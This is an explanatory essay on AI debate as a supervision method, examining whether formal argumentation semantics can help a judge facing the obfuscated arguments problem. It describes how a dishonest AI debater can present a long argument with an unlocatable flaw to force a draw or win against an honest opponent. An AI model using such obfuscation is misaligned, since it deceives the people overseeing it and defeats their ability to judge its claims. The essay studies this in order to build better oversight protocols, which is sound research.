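# Whether formal argumentation semantics help with the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate

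## What is the obfuscated arguments problem?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. It is meant to let people train and check AI systems on questions that no person could judge unaided. A major obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the error in a feasible amount of time. The honest debater then can't show the judge which step is wrong.

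Formal argumentation, a field between logic and computer science, has methods for turning a dispute into a graph and computing from the graph which claims to accept. Whether these methods would help a judge depends on what goes wrong in the debate.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. In training, a model plays this game many times, typically against a copy of itself, and learns to do whatever wins.

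Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute to a statement that the judge can assess, without listing every consideration about beaches, prices and weather. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree, far too large to show anyone, and a debate as a single path through it.

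One path can be evidence about the whole tree because the debaters compete to choose it. If Alice's case had a flaw anywhere, Bob would have steered the debate towards it, so a path that ends in a sound statement suggests that the rest of the tree is sound. This reasoning depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example of counting primes shows the mechanism most clearly. Alice states how many primes are below some enormous number and how many are below half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is false. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 rounds, whereas checking every number would take about 10^30 tests.

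Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, generalizes this. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, it can answer the questions in the class P alone. If one AI system offers solutions for it to check, it can answer those in the class NP. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with polynomially many rounds extends this to PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play produces the right answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of places in the transcript the judge has to look at need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

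These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to identify which half Alice has miscounted, and unlimited computing power means he always can. A real system might have good reason to think the total is wrong without knowing which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results only analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

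### The physics debates of 2020

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then both at OpenAI, describe trying the game with people in every role. The debaters knew physics well and argued over physics problems, including one about melting icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges were crowd workers who had passed a short critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debated problems were beyond them.

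The researchers spent much of the project repairing the debate rules. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and had the debate recurse into one of them, making the disputed claim the topic of the next round. One debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice together with an air bubble inside it. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy cannot know which meaning will later be convenient. (Human debaters cannot be copied, so a teammate stood in.) Debaters also had to give up a small part of their score to choose where to recurse. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains the points on reaching it, while a dishonest one looking for a mistake that does not exist keeps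 losing points.

That last rule works only if the honest debater does know where the mistake is, and in some debates the honest expert did not. Barnes and Christiano define the troublesome arguments by their structure. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and:

- a small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that no naive way of going through it is likely to hit a flaw;
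- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Such arguments are a problem because some honest arguments look the same. In the honest case, both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument for it is long and conjunctive, meaning that nearly all of its steps must hold. Like an obfuscated argument, it is far too large to search for errors at random. The dishonest debater claims that it contains errors but says that they can't locate them.

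Barnes and Christiano add a further condition, which matters a good deal for any remedy. The honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that an opponent could be expected to point out a flaw if there were one. If the judge has reason to expect this, the opponent's failure to point out a flaw is evidence that the argument is sound, which helps the judge distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

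Under these conditions, the judge faces a complicated argument that one debater says has a low total risk of error and the other says has a high one. Checking a step hardly helps, because every step in an honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

Judges also can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length or complexity, because honest arguments can be long and complex too. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees for honest arguments about their physics problems, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In an honest argument about three icebergs, it took more than 20 nodes to follow just one branch to a leaf, a statement simple enough to put before the judge. The two sides barely disagreed at the leaves, where the widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often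 needed to be at least 99% sure, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask. The requirement is so strict because small doubts compound over many steps. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74%, and at 96% each it falls to 29%. The verdict on the whole argument can therefore depend on the difference between 96% and 99%, which a layperson assessing a statement about buoyancy can hardly detect.

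The experimental evidence for this is thin, though the theoretical case is much stronger. Barnes told Daniel Filan, in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce obfuscated arguments at will. The team had come up with a number of them and looked them over, and the strategy seemed to work. When a reader of the original post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". The physics debates therefore show that competent, honest people got stuck in this way, but not how often a fresh expert would.

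### Knowing that a flaw exists without knowing where

The standard illustration comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. It is easy to show that such a number is composite, because fast tests such as Miller–Rabin can do so without finding a factor. Finding the factors is very hard, and no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

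Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none between X and its square root. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which, for any X, would amount to factoring the number. Each correct reply would halve the range, and about 1,024 of them would pin down the smaller factor. (The range stops at the square root because one prime factor lies below it and the other above, so over the full range the honest debater would always know which claim to reject.) *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with many intervals instead of two. Whichever interval the honest debater picks, the opponent divides it further, and searching the smaller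 intervals is no easier.

The honest debater also has a proof that the test is always right when it declares a number composite. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the proof consists of a lemma and a step from the lemma to the correctness of the test. The dishonest debater can respond with the same objection the honest debater uses, that one of the steps is wrong but they cannot say which. The exchange stays nearly symmetrical however far the two sides expand their arguments.

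Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, because the two arguments look too different. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a short correctness proof is far easier than factoring a huge number, so the failure to find a mistake would count in the proof's favour. They worry more about subjects such as physics, where they saw no similarly obvious difference. The factoring example does show that someone who knows an argument is flawed may still need an enormous amount of computation to find the flaw, but it does not show how common such cases are.

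*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a technical post from 2024, explores debate rules that let the honest debater test whether the opponent can solve the problems it claims it can. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own choosing, gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent and asks about its factors. Because the honest debater already knows the answer, it can catch an opponent that falsely claims to be able to answer such questions. This works for factoring but not in general, because for some classes of problem nobody can efficiently produce a typical question together with its solution. The post constructs one such class from a cryptographic hash function.

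In an example from the same post, an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 smaller steps that a person could judge. Written out in full, the argument has a million steps. A two-level debate needs only about 2,000, because the debaters expand just the one step they dispute. If the honest debater cannot tell which step to dispute, every step needs expanding and the saving is lost. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and give to a checker that may use randomness. The original hope was that a judge could trust conclusions anywhere in the class PSPACE.

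### One false subclaim in a hundred

As a running example, suppose a claim rests on 100 subclaims, all of which must hold, and one is false but nobody knows which. A judge who checks one subclaim at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and needs to check 50 for an even chance. Now suppose an honest argument has the same form, but all 100 of its subclaims are true. If a judge starts out thinking that an argument is equally likely to be the flawed one or the honest one, checks 50 subclaims and finds nothing wrong, the probability that it is flawed is still one in three.

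The case is hard mainly because all the subclaims must hold, and less because there are so many of them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, compare it with a claim that needs the support of only a majority of the published papers on some topic. If Alice says two thirds of the papers support the claim when there is no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of those she relies on, so Bob can check one of them at random and catch her with probability at least 1/4. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper overturns the majority, and Bob has to check all 50. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that where debaters cannot locate flaws, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or so robust that it fails only when it contains many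 flaws. The claim with 100 subclaims is not robust in this sense, because it fails if any one of them is false.

Researchers still treat the problem as open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research strategy, says that whether and how a modified debate could avoid obfuscated arguments is "an area of active research". In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outline how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. One of the assumptions their case needs is the absence of obfuscated arguments, which they note a dishonest debater can use to force a draw in the older protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. They claim only to mitigate the problem, and only for conclusions that small errors in the subclaims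 cannot easily overturn. The honest twin is about as sensitive to such errors as a 100-step argument can be. In October 2026 Li and colleagues improved on those rules for the same class of problems, and proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box.

### What a graph might add

An argument graph is a diagram whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks or supports. A semantics is a rule for computing from the graph which arguments to accept, or how strong each one is. The graph of the running example has a node for the main claim, 100 nodes for the subclaims it depends on, and nodes for any objections the debaters raise.

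Much of the trouble in the 2020 debates came from debaters who dodged or shifted their ground. Formal argumentation semantics might help with this, because a graph shows the judge every step and objection. A fixed rule then determines the verdict, so neither a debater's eloquence nor a judge's fatigue can change it. But a judge facing an obfuscated argument has three different tasks, and a tool that does one of them well may not help with the others.

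Computing a verdict means applying the rule to the graph as it stands. This requires only the nodes, the arrows and any numbers attached to them, with no knowledge of physics or prime numbers.

Finding the false step requires knowledge about the world. If subclaim 37 is the false one, its node and arrow look exactly like those of subclaim 38, unless someone who knows it is false has drawn an attack on it. In the factoring case, knowing where to draw that attack is as hard as factoring the number.

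The judge must also decide how far to trust a step that nobody has checked. The honest debater in the running example cannot name the false subclaim but knows there is exactly one, so each of the 100 subclaims has a 1% chance of being false. A judge who considers them one at a time will therefore find each 99% likely to be true. If 99% is enough for acceptance, the judge will accept all 100 subclaims and the conclusion drawn from them, which is certainly unsupported because one subclaim is false.

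## What verdict does an attack graph give when nobody can find the false step?

The usual way to compute a verdict from an argument graph comes from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, leaving out their wording and inner structure. The aim was to make precise an old saying about quarrels, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

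Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A says their governments cannot negotiate because B's government does not recognize A's. B replies that A's government does not recognize B's either. A then calls B's government a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognize it. A's first argument and B's reply attack each other, since each speaker blames the other's side for the deadlock. A's remark about terrorism attacks B's reply.

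### Grounded and preferred extensions

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. It defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and a preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A graph can have several preferred extensions, each a position that someone could hold and defend.

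Every graph has exactly one grounded extension. The algorithm for computing it starts with the empty set, adds every argument that the current set defends, and repeats this step until a round adds nothing.

The empty set defends only arguments without attackers, so the first round in the quarrel adds just the remark about terrorism. That remark attacks the reply, which is the only attacker of the opening argument, so the second round adds the opening argument. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension consists of the first speaker's two arguments. Here it is also the only preferred extension.

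Without the remark about terrorism, two arguments remain and each attacks the other. Neither enters the grounded extension in the first round, so it stays empty. Each argument forms its own preferred extension. Dung gives a well-known example with the same graph. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. In such a tie, grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while preferred semantics allows either one but not both.

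### How ASPIC+ builds arguments

Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given. The running example needs an account of where they come from, because its 100 subclaims and its main claim are connected. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, by Modgil and Prakken, describes a widely used one. In ASPIC+, an argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules to reach a conclusion. Premises are either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption.

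In Modgil and Prakken's example, if John was in Holland Park this morning, and Holland Park is in London, it follows strictly that John was in London. A witness, Jan, says that he met John in Amsterdam around the same time. Jan's testimony contradicts the premise that John was in Holland Park, so it attacks both that premise and the argument that John was in London. In ASPIC+, an attack on one part of an argument is always an attack on every larger argument that contains that part. A single successful attack on subclaim 37 would therefore defeat the argument for the main claim.

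A debater can attack an ordinary premise, the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or the defeasible step itself (for example, by pointing out that Jan is a friend of John's and has a reason to lie). The debater cannot directly attack the conclusion of a strict rule. As Modgil and Prakken explain, anyone with reason to think such a conclusion is false must think that something is wrong with what it rests on. The honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in this position.

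ASPIC+ can express that position through transposition. If a strict rule leads from p and q to r, transposition adds a rule from p and not-r to not-q, and another from q and not-r to not-p. For a strict rule with 100 premises, it adds 100 rules, one for inferring that each subclaim is false if the main claim is false and the other 99 subclaims are true. Modgil and Prakken recommend including these rules, partly because a system without them can accept contradictory conclusions.

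ASPIC+ also lets users rank premises and rules by priority. An attack on a premise fails if the attacking argument is strictly weaker than that premise. Dung's definitions then apply to the attacks that succeed.

### If nobody attacks a step

Suppose the dishonest debater puts forward the 100 subclaims as ordinary premises, with a strict rule leading from all of them to the main claim. This gives 101 arguments, one for each subclaim and one for the main claim. If the honest debater cannot name a false step and so makes no attack, the graph has no arrows. Grounded semantics then accepts all 101 arguments in the first round, including the false subclaim and the main claim. Preferred semantics gives the same result.

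The rules are working as intended here. Dung compares default reasoning to arguing with Nature, where a conclusion stands as long as no counterargument appears. That is sensible when the judge can expect any existing counterargument to be found, but Barnes and Christiano's definition of the problem rules out that expectation.

### If the honest debater attacks steps at random

An honest debater can block the main claim by picking subclaims at random and simply asserting that they are false. In ASPIC+, "subclaim 12 is false" and subclaim 12 attack each other. If they have equal priority, grounded semantics accepts neither of them, and it does not accept the main claim either. Any debater could block any claim this way, even a true one.

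A fairer test has the debaters argue out each challenged subclaim. Suppose the dishonest debater can produce a defence that defeats an attack on any true subclaim, but cannot produce one for the false subclaim. The honest debater attacks k different subclaims. If one of the attacks targets the false subclaim, nothing defeats that attack, so grounded semantics accepts it and leaves out the main claim. If all k attacks target true subclaims, grounded semantics accepts the defences in the first round, then the challenged subclaims and the main claim in the second.

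The probability that k attacks hit the flaw is k/100, so ten attacks expose it one time in ten. The judge would have the same chance by checking ten steps without a graph. In the million-step argument described earlier, a thousand random attacks would find a single flaw with a probability of 0.1%.

When the attacks miss the false step, the verdict is also stronger than the evidence justifies. A judge who began at even odds between a flawed argument and an honest one, and who has seen ten attacks fail, should still assign a 47% probability to the argument being flawed. Grounded semantics accepts the main claim outright, as it would after no attacks or after 99 failed ones.

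The honest debater could instead ask for reasons. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes formal dialogues in which asking why a premise holds counts as an attack, and whoever stated the premise must then argue for it. The honest debater can ask this about all 100 subclaims without knowing which is false, but the dishonest debater can answer each question with another 100 subclaims. If the new inferences are valid, the argument for the false subclaim must contain a false premise, which is now one of 10,000.

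### If the honest debater attacks only the conclusion

The honest debater knows that the main claim is false. Suppose the debater puts this forward as a single ordinary premise, the denial, and that all premises have equal priority. There are now 101 contested premises: the 100 subclaims and the denial. They cannot all be true, but any 100 of them can be true together.

The argument for the main claim attacks the denial, which is an ordinary premise. Without transposition, the denial would attack nothing in return, because the main claim follows by a strict rule, and grounded semantics would accept the false claim. With transposition, the denial and any 99 subclaims together form an argument against the remaining subclaim.

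Each of the 101 premises then has exactly one counterargument, which uses the other 100 as its premises. The counterargument to the denial is the dishonest debater's argument for the main claim. The graph has 202 arguments if we count each premise as an argument by itself. Each counterargument attacks the premise it contradicts and the 100 other counterarguments, which all use that premise, so there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 attacks.

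Grounded semantics accepts no argument in this graph, and therefore none of the 101 premises. Its computation starts by accepting the arguments that have no attacker. Here every argument uses at least one contested premise, and every contested premise has a counterargument, so every argument has an attacker and the computation stops in its first round.

The graph has 101 preferred extensions, each leaving out a different premise. The one that leaves out subclaim 12 contains the other 100 premises and the counterargument to subclaim 12. No member of this set attacks another. Its only attackers are the other 100 counterarguments, and the counterargument to subclaim 12 attacks all of them, so the set is admissible. Nothing can be added to it, because that counterargument attacks every argument outside the set.

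There are no other preferred extensions. Every nonempty admissible set must include a counterargument to defend its members, and it can include only one because any two counterarguments attack each other. The set is therefore a subset of the extension built around that counterargument.

So there are 101 preferred extensions, each of which drops one premise. One of them drops the denial and accepts the main claim. The other 100 keep the denial and each drop a different subclaim. Every subclaim, including the false one, belongs to 100 of the 101 extensions.

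A known result for classical logic gives the same count. A subset of a set of statements is maximally consistent if it contains no contradiction but adding any other statement from the set would create one. When arguments are classical deductions and attacks target their premises, the preferred extensions correspond one to one with the maximally consistent subsets of the premises. *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation* (2014) studies which argumentation systems have this property. The 101 premises contradict one another only when all are present, so there are 101 maximally consistent subsets, each leaving out one premise.

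If the final inference is only defeasible, the denial can attack the main claim directly, and transposition no longer applies. If the denial and the main claim count as equally strong, grounded semantics accepts neither, but it accepts all 100 subclaims, including the false one, because nothing attacks them.

### Counting extensions

Counting preferred extensions as votes doesn't show which debater is right. The honest debater's denial appears in 100 of the 101 extensions. The honest twin from the running example is an argument whose 100 subclaims are all true. If a dishonest opponent denies its conclusion with a single premise, the graph is the same, so the false denial also appears in 100 of the 101 extensions.

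A vote among the preferred extensions goes against whichever side has stated more premises. Suppose the honest debater in the original case gives a full argument against the main claim, which also rests on 100 ordinary premises and a strict rule. The 200 contested premises again cannot all be true, but any 199 can be. Transposition gives each premise a counterargument built from the other 199. As before, the grounded extension is therefore empty and there are 200 preferred extensions. Half of these drop one of the dishonest debater's premises and reject the main claim, and the other half drop one of the honest debater's premises and accept it.

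If the argument for a claim has m premises and the argument against it has n, there are m + n preferred extensions, of which m reject the claim and n accept it. A debater could improve the count by merging 100 subclaims into one long premise. Counting extensions would therefore reward debaters for hiding steps that the graph is meant to display.

### Breaking the tie with priorities

Modgil and Prakken leave the ranking of premises to the user. They give two ways to work out an argument's strength, one based on its weakest parts and the other on the last defeasible rules it applies. The choice makes no difference in the running example, which has no defeasible rules, so both methods compare the premises. Under their preferred comparison, a counterargument fails if any of its premises ranks below the premise it attacks.

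Applied to the version with 101 contested premises, different rankings lead grounded semantics to different verdicts:

| Ranking of the premises | Premises accepted | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | None | Undecided |
| Denial below every subclaim, subclaims equal | All 100 subclaims | Accepted |
| Denial above every subclaim, subclaims equal | The denial only | Rejected |
| Subclaim 37 below everything else, the rest equal | All except subclaim 37 | Rejected |
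| Subclaim 12 below everything else, the rest equal | All except subclaim 12 | Rejected |

If subclaim 37 is the false one, only the fourth ranking identifies it, and a judge who could supply that ranking would already know where the flaw was. The fifth ranking gives an equally definite verdict, but it rejects a true subclaim and accepts the false one.

To decide the main claim alone, the judge only needs to know whether the denial deserves more trust than the weakest subclaim, which is close to the question the judge could not answer. If the judge ranks the denial higher, the same ranking applied to the honest twin would reject a true claim. Comparing weakest premises also ignores how 100 small doubts add up, and accounting for that would require numerical strengths.

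Priorities can still be useful when there is independent evidence for them. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses an AI model to score the credibility of retrieved evidence. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. This can work when one source is good and the other is poor, but it doesn't help with 100 steps that all look equally plausible. Items with equal scores don't attack each other in this method, so two contradictory items can both enter the grounded extension.

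### Graphs of the same shape

Switching to another semantics does not offer a way out if its definition refers only to the pattern of attacks. This is true of all fifteen semantics that *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (van der Torre and Vesic, 2017) compares against 27 principles. All fifteen therefore satisfy language independence, which the paper calls an obvious requirement. Suppose the arguments in two graphs can be paired so that one argument attacks another in the first graph exactly when their partners do so in the second. Language independence requires the semantics' extensions for the two graphs to match under that pairing. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, says the theory selects arguments "purely on the basis of the topology of the graph".

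If an obfuscated argument and an honest one yield graphs of the same shape, any such semantics must accept both main claims, reject both or leave both undecided. If the two kinds of argument are equally common, a judge who follows the computed verdict can do no better than chance. Adding priorities to the graphs changes nothing if the priorities also match.

The principle also applies within a single graph. Swapping the labels of subclaims 37 and 38 in the 202-argument graph leaves the pattern of attacks unchanged, so a semantics that returns only one extension must include both subclaims or neither, and cannot identify the false one. Some semantics in van der Torre and Vesic's survey are even less decisive. Naive semantics returns every maximal conflict-free set, whether or not it defends its members. In this graph, it returns the 101 preferred extensions and one additional set containing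 all 101 premises. The premises cannot all be true, but the set counts as conflict-free because no premise attacks another.

How much this limits a real debate depends on whether the two kinds of argument produce matching graphs. Barnes and Christiano's description suggests they can, because objecting that there is an error somewhere produces the same nodes and arrows whichever side does it.

Graphs from actual debates would rarely match node for node, since one argument might have 30 steps and another 45. Such differences help the judge only if they are related to honesty, which they may be in the factoring example but did not seem to be in the physics debates.

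### Evaluating the graph and choosing what to say

The verdict can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the graph, so none of these difficulties comes from computing it. Han and colleagues compute the grounded extension with the procedure described above, starting from the empty set. Every round adds at least one argument or ends the computation, so at most n rounds add arguments in a graph with n arguments. Each round takes a couple of passes through the list of attacks. For the graph with 202 arguments and 10,201 attacks, the computation stops after one round.

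Preferred semantics can take much more computation. A graph of thirty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments has 2^30 preferred extensions, or about a billion. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

Building the graph can also take a lot of computation. If each of the 100 subclaims has two alternative arguments for it, ASPIC+ counts every combination as a separate argument for the main claim, giving 2^100 arguments. In the running example, though, the graph is small and the answer is a tie, so a faster computer would not help the judge.

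Choosing what to put into the graph is harder than evaluating it. Strategic argumentation is the study of debaters who hold private arguments and decide which to reveal. Suppose a claim faces several public objections, and its defender privately holds arguments that each answer some of them. These arguments come in contradictory pairs, such as "the valve was open" and "the valve was closed". If the defender reveals both members of a pair, they attack each other and grounded semantics accepts neither. The defender therefore has to choose at most one argument from each pair and still answer every objection.

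This is the satisfiability problem in another form. Each pair corresponds to a variable that can be true or false, and each objection corresponds to a condition that the chosen values must meet. Anyone can check a proposed selection quickly by computing the grounded extension, but finding a selection that works is NP-complete.

A strategic debater already has the arguments and must find the right combination. The honest debater in the running example is worse off because it has no specific argument against subclaim 37 to reveal.

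Skilled play does not make up for the missing argument. Modgil explains that a formal dialogue's outcome matches the semantics if the participants play "logically perfectly", meaning they make every permitted argument that follows from their public statements. If the honest debater has asserted nothing, the public statements are the 100 subclaims, which yield no attacks on one another. The debaters can therefore meet Modgil's condition while the false claim wins. If the honest debater adds the denial, perfect play produces all 202 arguments and the 101-way tie.

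## Do numerical strengths register many small doubts?

Gradual semantics give each argument a numerical strength. An argument starts with a base score, and a formula adjusts it for the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Some of these formulas capture how a hundred small doubts add up, which ranking the premises does not, if the modeller draws the graph in the right way. But no formula that works from a separate score for each step can distinguish an obfuscated argument from a sound one with the same scores.

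### Two formulas for strength

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework is an argument graph with attack and support arrows, in which every argument a has a base score τ(a) between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics computes a final strength ρ(a) for each argument, also between 0 and 1. An argument with no incoming arrows keeps its base score. In a graph without cycles, the computation starts from those arguments and reaches the main claim in a single pass.

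One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, proposed it in 2016 as an aid to decisions with many considerations on each side. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another:

- combined attack A = 1 − the product of (1 − ρ(b)) over all attackers b;
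- combined support S = 1 − the product of (1 − ρ(b)) over all supporters b.

If there are no attackers, A is 0, and likewise for S. The final strength depends on which is larger:

- if A ≥ S, then ρ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) × (A − S);
- if S > A, then ρ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × (S − A).

If attack exceeds support by 0.3, the argument loses 30% of its base score. If support exceeds attack by 0.3, the argument gains 30% of the distance between its base score and 1.

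The quadratic energy semantics, from 2018, adds strengths where DF-QuAD multiplies. Let α be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, and let E = α² / (1 + α²). E is close to 0 when the two sides nearly balance and approaches 1 as the imbalance grows. Then:

- if α ≤ 0, ρ(a) = τ(a) × (1 − E);
- if α > 0, ρ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × E.

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) has a small example. The claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions has a base score of 0.7. An argument about costs to households and firms attacks it with strength 0.6, and an argument about investing the revenue in renewable energy supports it with strength 0.8. α is 0.2 and E is about 0.04, so quadratic energy raises the claim's strength to 0.71. DF-QuAD raises it to 0.76.

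The formulas can disagree by more than this. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim about AI and employment with a base score of 0.5, one attacker of strength 0.9, and two supporters of strengths 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.19, quadratic energy gives 0.37, and the restricted Euler-based semantics gives 0.41. These numbers aren't defined as probabilities, so nobody can check them against how often such claims turn out true. Researchers compare the formulas by whether they satisfy certain general principles and give results that look sensible on small examples.

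### A hundred supporters

The obvious graph of the running example gives each of the 100 subclaims a base score of 0.99 and a support arrow to the main claim, which starts at 0.5. DF-QuAD then computes a combined support of 1 − 0.01^100, or 1 − 10^−200, which raises the main claim's strength to almost exactly 1.

Suppose the judge discovers that subclaim 37 is false and sets its score to zero. The main claim needs all 100 subclaims, so its strength should collapse, but it stays at almost exactly 1. Even with 99 subclaims at zero, the remaining one gives the main claim a strength of 0.995. Quadratic energy has the same problem, giving the main claim a strength of about 0.99995 both before and after the judge refutes subclaim 37.

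The reason is that a support arrow marks one of several alternative grounds for a claim, rather than a condition the claim requires. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni combine two supporters with strengths v and w as v + w − vw. This is also the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities v and w happens. The formula suits a claim backed by two witnesses when either would be enough. They also prove that a single supporter of strength 1 brings the combined support to 1, whatever the strengths of the other supporters. When subclaims must all hold, the relevant quantity is the probability that every event happens, which is vw for two independent events.

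Another formula of the same kind would not fix this. Under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, adding a supporter never lowers a claim's strength, whereas a claim never becomes more likely when it gains another requirement. Any semantics in which extra supporters raise a claim's strength will therefore misrepresent joint requirements if the modeller draws them as separate supporters.

### Drawing the doubts instead

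One way to express that all the subclaims must hold is to add a node for each subclaim stating that the subclaim is false, with a base score of 0.01 and an attack arrow to the main claim. The main claim starts with a base score of 1, meaning that it holds if no subclaim is false.

With this graph, DF-QuAD gives the main claim a strength of 0.99^100, or about 0.366, which equals the probability that all 100 subclaims are true if the doubts are independent. When the judge refutes subclaim 37, the corresponding doubt rises to 1 and the main claim's strength falls to 0, as it should.

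Quadratic energy handles the same graph less well. The 100 doubts add up to 1, which lowers the main claim's strength to 0.5. If the judge then refutes subclaim 37, the main claim keeps a strength of 0.20, even though a necessary condition for it is now known to be false. The formula also gives too little weight to a few small doubts, because it squares their sum. Ten doubts of 0.01 lower the main claim's strength only to 0.99, whereas ten independent steps, each with a 0.01 chance of being false, all hold with probability 0.90.

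The modeller also has to choose a semantics that can lower a base score of 1. Alfano and colleagues point out that the restricted Euler-based semantics and a semantics modelled on neural networks cannot do this. Both would leave the main claim at 1 however many doubts attack it. Alfano and colleagues propose a modified quadratic energy formula that accounts for the total amount of attack and support. It also gives 0.5 here, because the change makes no difference when there are no supporters.

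These differences can change the verdict. Han and colleagues, who apply gradual semantics to debates using scores from AI models, count a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. By that standard, the main claim in the running example would narrowly pass under quadratic energy and fail under DF-QuAD.

A modeller can also use arrows that start from a set of arguments. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, illustrate this with a picnic, which is a bad idea if bad weather is forecast and no friends are around. The two conditions together form a single attack on having the picnic. Suppose the conditions have scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and the picnic has a base score of 1. If the conditions attacked separately, DF-QuAD would reduce the picnic's score to 0.72. If they attack jointly, the picnic's score is 0.98 when the strength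 of the pair is the product of their scores, and 0.90 when it is the smaller of the two. The arrow shows that the conditions work together, but the modeller still has to decide how to combine their scores.

### The weakest link

The same decision comes up in ASPIC+, where an argument already contains all its premises. *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) compares two ways of scoring such an argument. Simple product multiplies the weights of all the argument's premises and inference rules, while weakest link takes the lowest of these weights. If the final inference in the running example has a weight of 1, the argument scores 0.366 under simple product and 0.99 under weakest link.

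The product method counts a premise again each time the argument uses it, so an argument that uses one premise of weight 0.99 a hundred times would also score 0.366, even though only one premise could be false.

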